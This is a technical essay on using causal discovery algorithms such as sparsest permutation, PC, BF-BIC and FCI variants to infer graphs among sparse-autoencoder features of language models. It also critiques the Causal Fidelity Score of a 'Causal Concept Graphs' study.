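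A complete set of parts violates distributional faithfulness. Dropping a variable can remove the exact relation, but Casini and Baumgartner explain in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* that the missing part is usually a common cause of several remaining variables, so leaving it out tends to violate the Markov condition. They also doubt that a version of PC designed for deterministic data would solve this. In two sets of simulations, ordinary PC carried a severe risk of false positives even though the conditions were otherwise favourable.

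Along any direction in the residual stream, the value after a layer is the sum of the value before it and the contributions of the attention block and the MLP. A table with a column for each of these four quantities therefore contains an exact linear relation. If the three parts are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only 0.58 with the total, so looking for highly correlated pairs wouldn't reveal the relation.

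A table with a few dozen features rarely contains everything that determines one of them, so it usually has no exact relations. But it is also missing common causes, which the next section covers.

### Methods for exact relations

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several earlier methods for handling deterministic relations. One removes every variable that others determine. Others add rules or tests to detect these relations, for example by checking whether any uncertainty about a variable remains once the others are known. Another adapts PC to recognise when two variables carry the same information about a third. All of them identify the graph only up to an equivalence class, and none allows for unmeasured common causes.

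Li and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, found that exhaustive score-based search can handle deterministic relations under fairly mild assumptions. Exhaustive search is slow, so their method, DGES, limits its use and keeps most of the speed of a greedy search. DGES first finds the smallest groups of variables with an exact relation. It then runs a version of greedy equivalence search that takes these groups into account, and searches exhaustively only within each group and among its neighbours. They report that it works on both simulated and real data.

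If C is an exact copy of M, no method can determine from the table alone which of them is the parent of D, but an intervention can. Setting C at layer 5 leaves M at layer 3 unchanged, so if D changes, C influences D.

### Finding arrows by intervention

Mazaheri and colleagues propose using interventions to find the arrows in the first place, instead of just to orient arrows that independence tests have found. They use hard interventions, which set a variable and cut it off from its usual causes. On the cancelling example, their method works as follows:

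1. It sets each feature separately and records what changes. Setting M changes D but not N, setting D changes N, and setting N changes neither of the others.
2. It adds a provisional arrow wherever one feature could influence another through a chain. M influences D and D influences N, so it adds M → N.
3. It tests each provisional arrow while holding the target's other possible parents fixed. With D fixed, changing M still changes N, so M → N stays. In the chain M → D → N, N would not change and the method would delete the arrow.

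The method assumes intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which means that setting one variable must change another when a direct arrow from the first to the second is the only route left after other interventions have blocked the rest. In a linear model, this requires only that each arrow have a nonzero weight, so cancellation between routes doesn't matter. The method also solves the copying example. It recovers M → C → D because setting C changes D, but setting M while holding C fixed doesn't.

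Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows. With 1,000 rows per intervention and shifts of 10 noise standard deviations, its graph needed about 4 corrections to match the true one, counting each arrow added, removed or reversed. They compared it with PC plus interventions and with IGSP, a version of greedy SP that uses interventional data. When the simulations included cancelling paths, these two methods needed about 15 to 19 corrections, while the new method still recovered most of the graph. With shifts of only one standard deviation, the new method had no clear advantage.

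For 64 features, the method needs 64 single interventions and at most 2,016 follow-up tests. Biologists would struggle to run that many, especially since some tests require holding dozens of variables fixed, but in a neural network each test is just a batch of forward passes.

But large shifts can push activations far beyond their natural range. In the example with the dormant backup, setting P to 0 would reveal an arrow from P to B that never operates on ordinary inputs. Using values of P from other inputs would avoid this, but these smaller shifts need more rows. The method also doesn't cover cancellation that involves missing common causes.

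### Checks before fitting

Copies are fairly easy to detect from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much the standardised columns vary along different combinations. An eigenvalue near zero means that some combination hardly varies, and its eigenvector shows which columns are involved. For example, two columns with a correlation of 0.999 give an eigenvalue of about 0.001. This check also detects sums like the one in the amplifier, and DGES uses a similar calculation to find its groups. But the check only works if the table has more rows than columns. Yin and colleagues had nearly four times as many features per layer as sentences, so their covariance matrices would be singular even if no feature copied another.

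Refitting the graph on different samples can also reveal copies. With the near-copies above and samples of 300 rows, about 78% of fits using BIC would include C → D and about 22% would include M → D. Neither arrow would pass a 90% stability cutoff, although D would connect to C or M in almost every fit. Stability checks should therefore count near-copies as one group.

The simplest remedy is to merge near-duplicates before fitting. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) treats groups of scalars as single vector variables and points out that exact relations within a group need not cause problems between groups. For features, keeping one column per group is usually enough.

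When near-duplicate features are merged, the one kept should be the earliest. For example, a month feature at layer 3 might have a near-copy at layer 7 and influence a date feature at layer 5. If only the layer 7 copy is kept, the layer order allows only an arrow from date to month, which is false. Keeping the layer 3 feature allows the correct arrow, from month to date. Merging is also unlikely to create a cycle, because nearly all of the later copy's variation comes through the earlier one.

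Cancellation is harder to detect because the wrong graph can fit the table perfectly. If the layers determine the order, regressing each feature on its predecessors avoids the problem. If they don't, the network's weights may suggest where to look for cancellation. Ahmad and colleagues found that one component tended to respond more strongly to another when the direction it reads more closely matched the direction the other writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). A researcher can't tell from the match whether the response opposes the signal, so they would still need to change the first feature while holding the features on other routes fixed.

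## Where linear equations with independent errors fail

In a real network, the equations aren't linear and the errors aren't independent, which can mislead SP in further ways. The error in a feature's equation consists of nonlinear effects and the effects of variables missing from the table. If two features share some of these effects, their errors are dependent, and SP can represent that dependence only with an arrow between the features.

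Non-normal errors aren't a problem by themselves. Oh and colleagues note that arguments based on the precision matrix also apply to linear SEMs with such errors. The six failures below come from nonlinear, varying or missing influences, and knowing the order of the layers doesn't fix any of them.

### Thresholds

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and an SAE feature is zero below some threshold. Suppose that Z is a standard normal quantity early in the network and that two later features each read it through a threshold:

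X = max(0, Z) + e_X
Y = max(0, Z) + e_Y

The errors are independent with variance 0.1. The true graph is X ← Z → Y, so X and Y are independent given Z. A linear test nevertheless finds them strongly dependent:

1. max(0, Z) equals Z/2 + |Z|/2. Since |Z| is uncorrelated with Z, a linear regression on Z removes only the first half.
2. What remains of X is |Z|/2, minus its average, plus e_X. The same |Z|/2 remains in Y.
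3. The shared part has a variance of 0.091, so the partial correlation of X and Y is 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.1) = 0.48.

All six orderings then give three arrows, and SP returns a triangle of undirected edges. Even if the layers supply the order Z, X, Y, the regression produces a false arrow from X to Y with a weight of 0.48, although setting X inside the network would not change Y.

Yin and colleagues defend their linear equations by arguing that a real nonlinear influence almost always leaves some nonzero linear coefficient, and that the lasso's penalty filters out weak dependences whatever their source. The first argument addresses missing arrows, not false ones. The second helps only if the false dependences are weak, and one of 0.48 is stronger than many real influences.

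One fix is to allow nonlinear equations. *Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data via Truncated Basis Function Scores* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) replaces each column with several polynomials of it and computes BIC on the expanded data. BOSS and GRaSP can use this score, called BF-BIC, without other changes. The table shows how nonlinear terms in Z affect the example. Its last column gives the number of data rows at which a test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of producing the false arrow.

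| Powers of Z in the regression | Partial correlation of X and Y | Rows for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.48 | 18 |
| up to Z² | 0.10 | 380 |
| up to Z⁴ | 0.04 | 2,000 |

No finite polynomial has a sharp corner, so some false dependence always remains. With more terms, weak but real arrows also need more rows of data to be detected, because BIC penalizes every coefficient. BF-BIC expands the child as well as the parent, so each arrow adds nine coefficients with three polynomials per feature and sixteen with four.

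### Interactions from attention and gating

In a linear equation, each parent's contribution doesn't depend on the other parents' values. Attention doesn't work this way, because it multiplies the information from an earlier token by a weight that depends on both that token and the current one. Many MLPs also multiply two projections of the same vector, so that one gates the other.

Suppose a gate G is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, V is standard normal and independent of G, and a later feature is Y = G × V. The covariance of V and Y is 0.5, but G has zero covariance with both. Linear SP therefore connects V to Y and leaves G unconnected, even though G determines whether V is passed on to Y.

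For on/off features, the result depends on how often the features are active. An exclusive-or feature is active when exactly one of A and B is active, and an "and" feature is active when both are. The table assumes that A and B are independent.

| How often A and B are each active | Correlation of A with the exclusive-or | Correlation of A with the "and" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
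| 5% | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

When A and B are each active 50% of the time, linear SP returns no arrows for their exclusive-or. At 5%, they are rarely active together, so the exclusive-or is nearly the same as their sum, and SP recovers the correct collider. The fitted equation, 0.005 + 0.9A + 0.9B, explains 90% of the variance. But even though the graph is correct, the equation badly mispredicts the effect of switching on both features, giving 1.8 when the true value is 0.

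Sparse activity has the opposite effect on an "and". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found "and" features in models that add two-digit numbers, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. If the order of the two numbers matters, each condition holds for 10% of their 10,000 addition prompts. The feature's correlation with each condition is then 0.30, and the best linear equation predicts 0.19 when both conditions hold, although the feature's actual value is 1. If each condition held for only 1% of prompts, the correlation would fall to 0.10 and the arrows from the conditions to the feature would be easy to miss.

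Adding products as extra predictors handles interactions between pairs, but 64 features have 2,016 pairwise products. BF-BIC omits products and assumes that the parents' effects add up. It would still miss the exclusive-or at 50%, but could detect the gate because it also models powers of the child, and Y² tends to be larger when G is 1.

Even with a perfect independence test, SP can't fully recover the graph of an exclusive-or whose inputs are each on half the time. Any two of the three variables are independent, but they become dependent given the third. All six orderings therefore give two arrows, so SP returns three tied graphs, each a collider with a different variable in the middle. The tie remains when noise flips the exclusive-or on 10% of inputs, so determinism isn't the cause. The order of the layers does help here, because it shows which variable comes last.

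### Features that are mostly zero

A zero in an SAE column can stand for many different states of the network. The SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its reading is below the threshold, but the language model still uses the activation vector, including any signal below that threshold.

In the chain M → D → N from the first section, M and N have a correlation of 0.58, which disappears when D is held fixed. Suppose the table instead records the amount by which D exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and D exceeds the threshold on only 5% of inputs. Controlling linearly for this column lowers the correlation only to 0.53, because the column is always zero on the other 95% of rows and so controls for nothing there.

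Biologists have the same problem with single-cell data, where measurement often misses a gene's activity and records zero. In *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts*, Dai, Ng and colleagues (2024) prove that, under their assumptions, these zeros preserve every dependence among the true values but generally remove independences that require conditioning. The inferred graph is therefore too dense. Their model includes zeros produced by a fixed threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE.

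Their fix is to run each test only on the rows where every variable it conditions on is nonzero. In the example, the nonzero values of D are exact apart from a constant, so controlling for D in those rows makes M and N uncorrelated again.

But this repair quickly runs out of rows. With 10,000 rows and features that are independently active on 5% of them, conditioning on one feature leaves 500 rows and conditioning on two leaves 25. SP conditions on all features earlier in the ordering, so with ten features, the test for the last pair conditions on eight others, and about one row in 26 billion would have all eight active. The repair suits PC much better than SP because PC starts with small conditioning sets.

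It also assumes that whether a feature drops to zero depends only on that feature's own value. A TopK SAE violates this because it keeps only the k largest activations, so whether a feature is zeroed also depends on the other features. If all features are active equally often, the average correlation between pairs of on/off columns is −1/(n − 1), where n is the size of the dictionary. That is −0.016 for 64 features and negligible for 32,000, although features that often displace each other from the top k can be much more strongly related. If a table has on/off columns for the whole dictionary, every row sums to k, so the columns also have an exact linear relation. Reading the features before the TopK step avoids both problems, but the columns are then dense and harder to interpret.

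Another approach models the zeros directly. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) gives each variable two equations. One predicts the odds that the variable is nonzero, and the other predicts its average when it is nonzero. Both can use the parents' values, whether each parent is nonzero, and products of these.

With two equations per variable, the data can determine edge directions that a linear Gaussian model can't. Yu and colleagues prove that only one DAG fits if the equation for the odds contains, for each parent, a term that depends on that parent's value alone. But the proof doesn't apply directly to SAE features, which are never negative, because it assumes that nonzero values follow a normal distribution.

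Sparsity also makes inhibition hard to detect. If two features are each active on 1% of rows and never together, their correlation is only −0.01, and a test at the 5% level needs about 38,000 rows to have a 50% chance of detecting it. Inhibitory links can matter a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for known entities that suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining a hallucination requires explaining why a "can't answer" feature was inactive.

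### Arrows that exist on some prompts only

Because attention depends on the prompt, one feature can influence another on some prompts and not on others. Suppose that M raises D with a weight of 1 on 10% of prompts and has no effect on the rest. If M and the error in D each have variance 1, the correlation over all prompts is about 0.10, and a test needs about 420 rows to have a 50% chance of detecting the arrow. The fitted weight is 0.1, but the true weight on any given prompt is either 1 or 0.

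Pooling can also create arrows. Suppose half of the prompts are news and half are code, and M and N are independent with variance 1 within each half. If both features are 2 units higher on average in news, their pooled correlation is 0.5.

*Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) calls such connections emergent edges. They join pairs of variables that no independence test on the pooled data can separate, even though no graph in the mixture connects them. With a mixture, one therefore needs interventions to find the connections as well as to direct them. The number of interventions the paper's method uses grows with the square of the number of variables.

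Observational data can still help under extra assumptions. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) shows that the FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden causes, can recover the union graph, which contains every arrow that appears in at least one member of the mixture. The result assumes faithfulness and a condition on the members' orderings. A fixed order of layers should make the ordering condition easier to satisfy. An arrow in the union graph means only that the influence exists on some prompts.

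Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*, use the rank of a probability table to remove false edges. If two groups of variables are independent within each of k populations, their joint probability table is a sum of k rank-one tables, so its rank is at most k. A table for two binary variables always has rank at most 2, so the test needs larger groups. In their worked example, one low-rank table removes four false edges and keeps a true edge within one of the groups.

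If the prompt types are known, one can fit a separate graph for each. But if 1,000 rows are split into ten groups, the weakest partial correlation that a test at the 1% level can detect rises from about 0.08 to 0.26. One can instead keep all the rows together and add the prompt type as a column at the start of the ordering. This removes the false arrow between M and N in the example, but it doesn't help when the weights differ between types.

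The groups should be based on properties of the text, such as its template or language, and not on the model's activations or answers. Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly conditions on something the features influence. This can make independent features dependent, as fixing the collider D did for M and N.

### Hidden causes

A table of network features can omit common causes in at least three ways. The dictionary may have no feature for some concept, the SAE's reconstruction error may carry information the features miss, or the cause may be at another token. In a table of last-token features, for instance, a name earlier in the prompt can influence several columns through attention.

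Large dictionaries don't eliminate the error. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for their small 18-layer model had 10 million features and left a normalised error of about 11.5%. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

Suppose a hidden quantity H influences M at layer 3 and D at layer 8, A influences only M, and B influences only D:

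M = A + H + e_M
D = B + H + e_D

A, B, H and the errors are independent, each with variance 1. The order A, B, M, D gives four arrows: A → M, B → D, M → D and A → D. The last two are false, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Putting D before M also gives four arrows, but the false ones are now D → M and B → M. The two orders tie, so SP returns both equivalence classes, and both are wrong. If the layer order rules out the second class, SP returns only the first, which still contains the false arrows M → D and A → D.

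A different kind of graph can represent the truth. In a partial ancestral graph (PAG), M ↔ D means that a hidden cause connects the two and neither influences the other. An arrow M → D means that M influences D, perhaps through other variables, and a circle at the end of an edge means that the data don't determine that end. BOSS-FCI and GRaSP-FCI, which Ramsey and colleagues describe in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, construct such a graph from an ordinary search. In the example, this works as follows:

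1. BOSS or GRaSP returns one of the graphs with four arrows, say the one with A → D.
2. The algorithm tests each connected pair given subsets of their neighbours. A and D are independent given nothing, so it deletes their edge.
3. M separates A from D in the remaining graph, but conditioning on M would make A and D dependent. M must therefore be a collider, with arrowheads from A and from D.
4. The same argument for M and B puts an arrowhead at D. The edge between M and D now has two arrowheads, which reveals the hidden cause.

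The repair's correctness proof requires distributional faithfulness, so the repair loses SP's main advantage. It also runs many independence tests on each pair of variables, and one false finding of independence deletes the edge between them. To reduce this risk, Ramsey and colleagues developed FCIT, which conditions only on sets that could block the paths between two variables in the current graph.

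LV-Dumb is a shortcut that converts the BOSS graph into a PAG without testing for hidden causes. It often matched FCIT's accuracy in simulations, although it can never produce a ↔ edge. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a method can find hidden causes.

In the example, A and B reveal H because each influences only one side. A table of network features may have no such variables. If omitted activations connect nearly every pair, no independences remain, and the PAG has circles at both ends of every edge. Knowing the layers adds an arrowhead at the later feature, since it can't influence the earlier one. The earlier feature may still be a cause of the later one or only share a cause with it.

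One could instead add the missing causes as columns, including features at earlier tokens and the SAE's error along the directions that later features read. But the error has no interpretation, and if the table includes every part of an activation, some columns may be exactly determined by others.

### Misread features

A feature may measure its concept with error. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 with weights and error variances of 1, suppose the table contains W = X2 + u instead of X2, where u is an independent measurement error of variance 1. Controlling for W removes only part of X2's influence:

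- The covariance of X1 and X3 falls from 1 to 1 − (1 × 2)/3 = 1/3.
- The remaining variances are 2/3 for X1 and 5/3 for X3.
- The partial correlation is therefore (1/3) / √(10/9) = 0.32.

SP adds a false arrow between X1 and X3, and has an even chance of doing so with about 40 rows. The arrow appears in the output as a shortcut around a feature that should have blocked the path. In this example, W's correlation with X2 is 0.82, which would look respectable in most evaluations of SAE features. For a test at the 1% level to leave out the false arrow half the time, the correlation must be about 0.97 with 1,000 rows and about 0.99 with 10,000.

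SAEs can misrepresent a concept systematically. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Its zeros are wrong for those two cities, but its nonzero values may be accurate, so dropping the rows where it is zero could help. If a feature also responds to unrelated text, its nonzero values are wrong too, and dropping those rows doesn't fix the problem.

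Mislabeling a feature is a separate problem, because it changes how we interpret the feature's arrows but not whether SP draws them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5.

Averaging several features that measure the same concept reduces the measurement error. With four measurements of X2 whose errors are independent, the partial correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.13. Matching features from SAEs trained with different seeds are an obvious source of such measurements, but they probably share some of their errors, which would reduce the gain. Training several SAEs also takes more compute than training one.

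### More rows can make the graph worse

If linear equations only approximate the network, the number of arrows can keep rising with the number of rows. The cutoff for partial correlations shrinks as rows are added, but a false partial correlation of 0.10 stays at 0.10 and eventually exceeds it.

A stricter penalty only increases the number of rows needed before a false arrow appears. With BIC's standard penalty, a false partial correlation of 0.10 produces an arrow from about 650 rows. Multiplying the penalty by 8 raises this threshold to about 7,000 rows, and multiplying it by 128 raises it to about 150,000. The same thresholds apply to a real influence of the same strength, so no penalty setting removes the false arrow and keeps the real one.

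Ramsey and colleagues saw signs of this in their simulations with basis functions. They generated data from random neural networks, which include interactions that their method doesn't model. With 100,000 rows and ten variables, a version of PC using their test added too many connections, even though they tried significance levels as low as 10⁻¹⁰. Both the test and the score also needed more polynomials and stricter settings as the number of rows grew. In each case they chose the settings that came closest to the true graph, which is unknown for the features of a language model.

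This behaviour can serve as a diagnostic, because extra rows are cheap to produce with a language model:

1. Fit the graph to nested samples of, say, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 independent rows, with the same significance level each time.
2. Count the arrows. If the linear model is right, the count should level off once the sample is large enough to show the real influences.
3. If the count keeps rising, refit the largest sample with curved terms, with products or within one prompt type. Use the same number of rows for both sides of each comparison, since a smaller sample would lose arrows anyway.

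Arrows that disappear in the third step probably came from the failure that the refit addresses. If none disappear, the new arrows may be real but weak, or may come from hidden causes or misread features. Intervening on a sample of them can distinguish these cases.

By contrast, dependent rows, such as tokens from one sentence, add false arrows at a rate that stays roughly constant as the number of sentences grows. Refitting on random halves of the data helps filter out chance findings, but it doesn't reveal misspecification either, because a false partial correlation of 0.48 appears in both halves.

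Checking the residuals is more direct. In a linear SEM, a feature's error is uncorrelated with the squares and products of its predecessors, but in the threshold example, the residual of X has a correlation of 0.65 with Z². If the variables are normally distributed, hidden causes and misread features don't produce such correlations, so finding none doesn't rule them out.

### Choosing between the repairs

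Each repair relaxes one or two assumptions and keeps the others.

| Repair | What it addresses | What it still assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS or GRaSP with BF-BIC | Thresholds and other curves | Parents' effects add up, no hidden causes | Weak arrows need more rows |
| Kernel independence tests | Curves and interactions | No hidden causes | Slow with many rows or features |
| Separate equations for zeros and values | Mostly-zero features, some interactions | No hidden causes, normal nonzero values | More coefficients per arrow |
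| Dropping rows with zeros | Values lost below a threshold | Zeros depend only on the feature's own value | Few rows left for SP's large conditioning sets |
| Separate fits by prompt type | Arrows that vary between types | Known types | Fewer rows per graph |
| BOSS-FCI or GRaSP-FCI | Hidden causes | Distributional faithfulness, a suitable score and test | Many undetermined directions |

Kernel tests make the weakest assumptions about the form of a dependence. They check for correlations between functions of the two variables, drawn from a very large family, so they can detect curves and interactions without a list of terms. In simulations by Ramsey and colleagues, a kernel test called KCI did well on graphs with 10 variables, but searches on larger graphs exceeded the 180-second limit. A faster approximation, RCIT, was less accurate on denser graphs.

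BOSS with BF-BIC was usually the best at directing arrows, and often more than 95% of the connections it reported were real. On a benchmark with 10 variables, 1,000 rows and additive effects, it found 90% of the true connections and no false ones. Its graphs still needed an average of 5.4 corrections, so some directions must have been wrong. These simulations show that the method can handle curved equations, which are only one of the difficulties with network features. The simulations all had independent errors and no hidden causes, and their continuous variables weren't mostly zero.

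Some repairs can be combined. FCIT run with a BF-BIC score and the matching test handles both curved equations and hidden causes. Ramsey and colleagues report running this combination on about 500,000 galaxies, so the number of rows needn't be an obstacle. For features, a sensible start is to group the prompts, remove unreliable columns and compare a linear fit with a curved one. A later section describes how much difference curved equations made on real activations. If hidden causes could explain an important arrow, a PAG represents the evidence more faithfully, even if it leaves most directions undetermined.

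### Linear on one prompt, nonlinear across prompts

Attribution graphs seem to contradict much of this, because their equations are linear and exact. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers, and then remove the other nonlinear steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record where each attention head looks and the factors by which the normalisation steps divide.
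2. They hold both fixed at the recorded values. Attention then only copies information with constant weights, and normalisation only divides by constants.
3. They add whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct as error nodes.

In the resulting model, each feature's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that depends on the attention pattern for this prompt. The model reproduces every activation and output on the prompt.

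In the gate example Y = G × V, the graph for a prompt with G = 1 has an edge of weight 1 from V to Y, and the graph for a prompt with G = 0 has an edge of weight 0. Both graphs are exact, but neither shows that Y depends on G, because freezing the gate makes it a constant. A regression over both kinds of prompt gives a weight of 0.5, which is wrong for both. A linear SEM requires one set of weights for all prompts, with errors that are independent of the parents, but the weight in these graphs changes with the prompt.

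Ameisen and colleagues describe this limitation with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". An attention score depends on products of features at two tokens, so it can't be written as a sum of single-feature effects.

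They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and worse further away. When they perturbed the frozen and original models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. So even for a single prompt, the linear equations describe small changes much better than large ones.

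SP couldn't use one of these graphs in any case. A single prompt gives one value per feature, so there are no correlations to test. The graph comes from the network's weights, and its order comes from the layers.

A general graph is hard to recover from the weights that are the same on every prompt. A network has to pass many features through a vector with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features can end up with large weights between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this difficulty.

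Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Five of the six families of weights are linear maps, but the sixth, which determines attention, multiplies pairs of inputs.

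Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so most weights hardly matter. But preserving 99% of the estimated total benefit of the helpful weights would require keeping 13.6% of them, or about 45 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would make the network sparser. With the features they used, the sparsest graph that fits a table could leave out many weights that the network relies on.

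## What happened when graphs were fitted to activations

Nobody appears to have run SP on activations, so the closest evidence comes from three studies that fitted other kinds of graph. Meherab and colleagues built "Causal Concept Graphs" over 64 features from one layer of GPT-2 Medium. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, takes the order of the layers as given and fits sparse regressions. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) jointly learns the features and the arrows between them. All three use linear equations and favour sparse graphs, but none compares orderings by how many arrows they need.

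| Method | Where the order comes from | How it limits the arrows | Main check on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | A search over orderings | Counts them | None on activations so far |
| Causal Concept Graphs | A penalty on loops | Penalises total weight | A score computed from the fitted equations |
| CircuitLasso | The order of the layers | Penalises total weight | Known circuits in small networks |
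| Temporal concept model | The order of the tokens, plus a fixed order within each token | Penalises total weight | Simulated data and known patterns in text |

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues wanted to know which concepts interact when a model reads a reasoning question. They took 300 questions from each of three datasets (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) and processed each dataset separately:

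1. They ran GPT-2 Medium on the questions and averaged the layer 12 activations over the tokens of each question.
2. They trained a TopK SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active per question.
3. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear equation for each, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the total weight and a penalty on loops.

The graphs have 226, 260 and 234 arrows. Meherab and colleagues report densities of 5.5–6.3%, but they divide by all 4,096 entries of a 64 × 64 table. A DAG over 64 features can have at most 2,016 arrows, so the graphs contain 11–13% of the possible arrows.

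The fitted graphs may not be DAGs. The loop penalty is zero only for a graph without loops, and the penalty for these graphs is about 0.0005, which Meherab and colleagues treat as effectively zero. But a loop between two features, with an arrow of weight 0.15 in each direction, would add to the penalty 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005.

Meherab and colleagues also trained each SAE, which has more than 500,000 weights, on only 300 questions, and the evaluation used the same questions. The reported prompt lengths for LogiQA are close to zero words because the dataset keeps its context in separate fields. If GPT-2 read only the field they measured, the LogiQA graph describes nearly empty prompts. They interpret the graph's chain-like shape as a sign of sequential deduction.

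Arrows between features of one layer can't be steps of the network's computation, but a graph of them can still be useful if the arrows mean something else. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) draw arrows from broad features to more specific ones and use the graph to improve the SAE. They choose all of a feature's parents together, because features that are merely active together, or that duplicate each other, can look like parents when judged pair by pair.

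### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

The main evidence for Causal Concept Graphs is the Causal Fidelity Score, which averages 5.65 for the graphs and 1.03 for a random baseline. The score is supposed to show that features with many outgoing arrows have large effects.

First, for a feature i, one sets its column in the table to zero and recomputes the fitted equations. The predicted value of another feature j is the sum of each parent's activation times its weight, so the prediction changes by exactly i's activation times W_ij, the weight of the arrow from i to j. Summing the absolute changes over all questions and averaging over i's targets gives

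effect of i = (total activation of i) × (average weight of i's outgoing arrows)

where only arrows with a weight above 0.01 count. Negative arrows drop out, so the score ignores inhibition.

Second, one pairs 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random features, and divides the effect of each feature in the first group by the effect of its random partner. A random feature's effect below 0.001 counts as 0.001, and a ratio above 10 counts as 10.

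Third, the score is the average of the 20 ratios.

The test never reruns GPT-2. The effect depends only on the fitted weights and the activations in the table, so it would be the same if every arrow were spurious. A regression that predicts umbrella sales from the number of wet pavements would also pass, since setting that number to zero changes the prediction.

The comparison with random features also inflates the score. Suppose that a chosen feature has a total activation of 100 and an average outgoing weight of 0.2, which gives an effect of 20. Against a random feature with an effect of 10, the ratio is 2. Against a random feature with no outgoing arrows, it is 20 / 0.001 = 20,000, which the cap reduces to 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing arrows and that many ratios reach the cap. If 52% of the random features had none, and the chosen features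 had no advantage over the rest, the score would be

0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.7

which is the reported result. Meherab and colleagues call their score a lower bound because the cap holds the ratios down. But without the cap, these ratios would depend mostly on the arbitrary floor of 0.001. Their proposed fix, comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, would remove this inflation but would still not test GPT-2.

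The random baseline is also hard to reconcile with the formula. It is 1.032 on all three datasets, supposedly by construction. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, two random draws would give an average of about 2.75, because a quarter of the pairs would score 10, from a real effect divided by the floor. The baseline therefore probably came from a different calculation.

Two other baselines, which choose features by the variance and the size of their activation, score 3.38 and 2.48. Neither uses the graph, so both can select features with no outgoing arrows. Removing the loop penalty lowers the graphs' score to 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. However, removing it also changes the weights and the number of outgoing arrows, which affect the score whether or not the order is right.

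### Reading the order off the scale

Least-squares fitting is also a problem because the variables' units can determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose that M has variance 1 and D = M + e_D, where the error e_D also has variance 1. The squared error of the model M → D is the variance of M plus the variance that remains in D once M is known. The squared error of D → M is the variance of D plus the variance that remains in M once D is known.

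| Data | Error of M → D | Error of D → M | Preferred by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | M → D |
| M multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | D → M |
| Both scaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |

Least squares points the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. SP tests only correlations and partial correlations, and the correlation is 0.71 in every row, so it returns an undirected edge each time.

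Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this makes some algorithms look much better than they are. In most simulations each variable inherits variance from its parents and adds its own, so variance grows along the arrows. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with less variance to one with more. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations. A value of 0.5 would mean that variance carries no information about the causal order.

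Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it. With 1,000 rows and up to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known methods that adjust all the weights together. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover the true graph or even its equivalence class. On real protein measurements varsortability was only 0.57, so success on raw simulated data may not carry over to real data.

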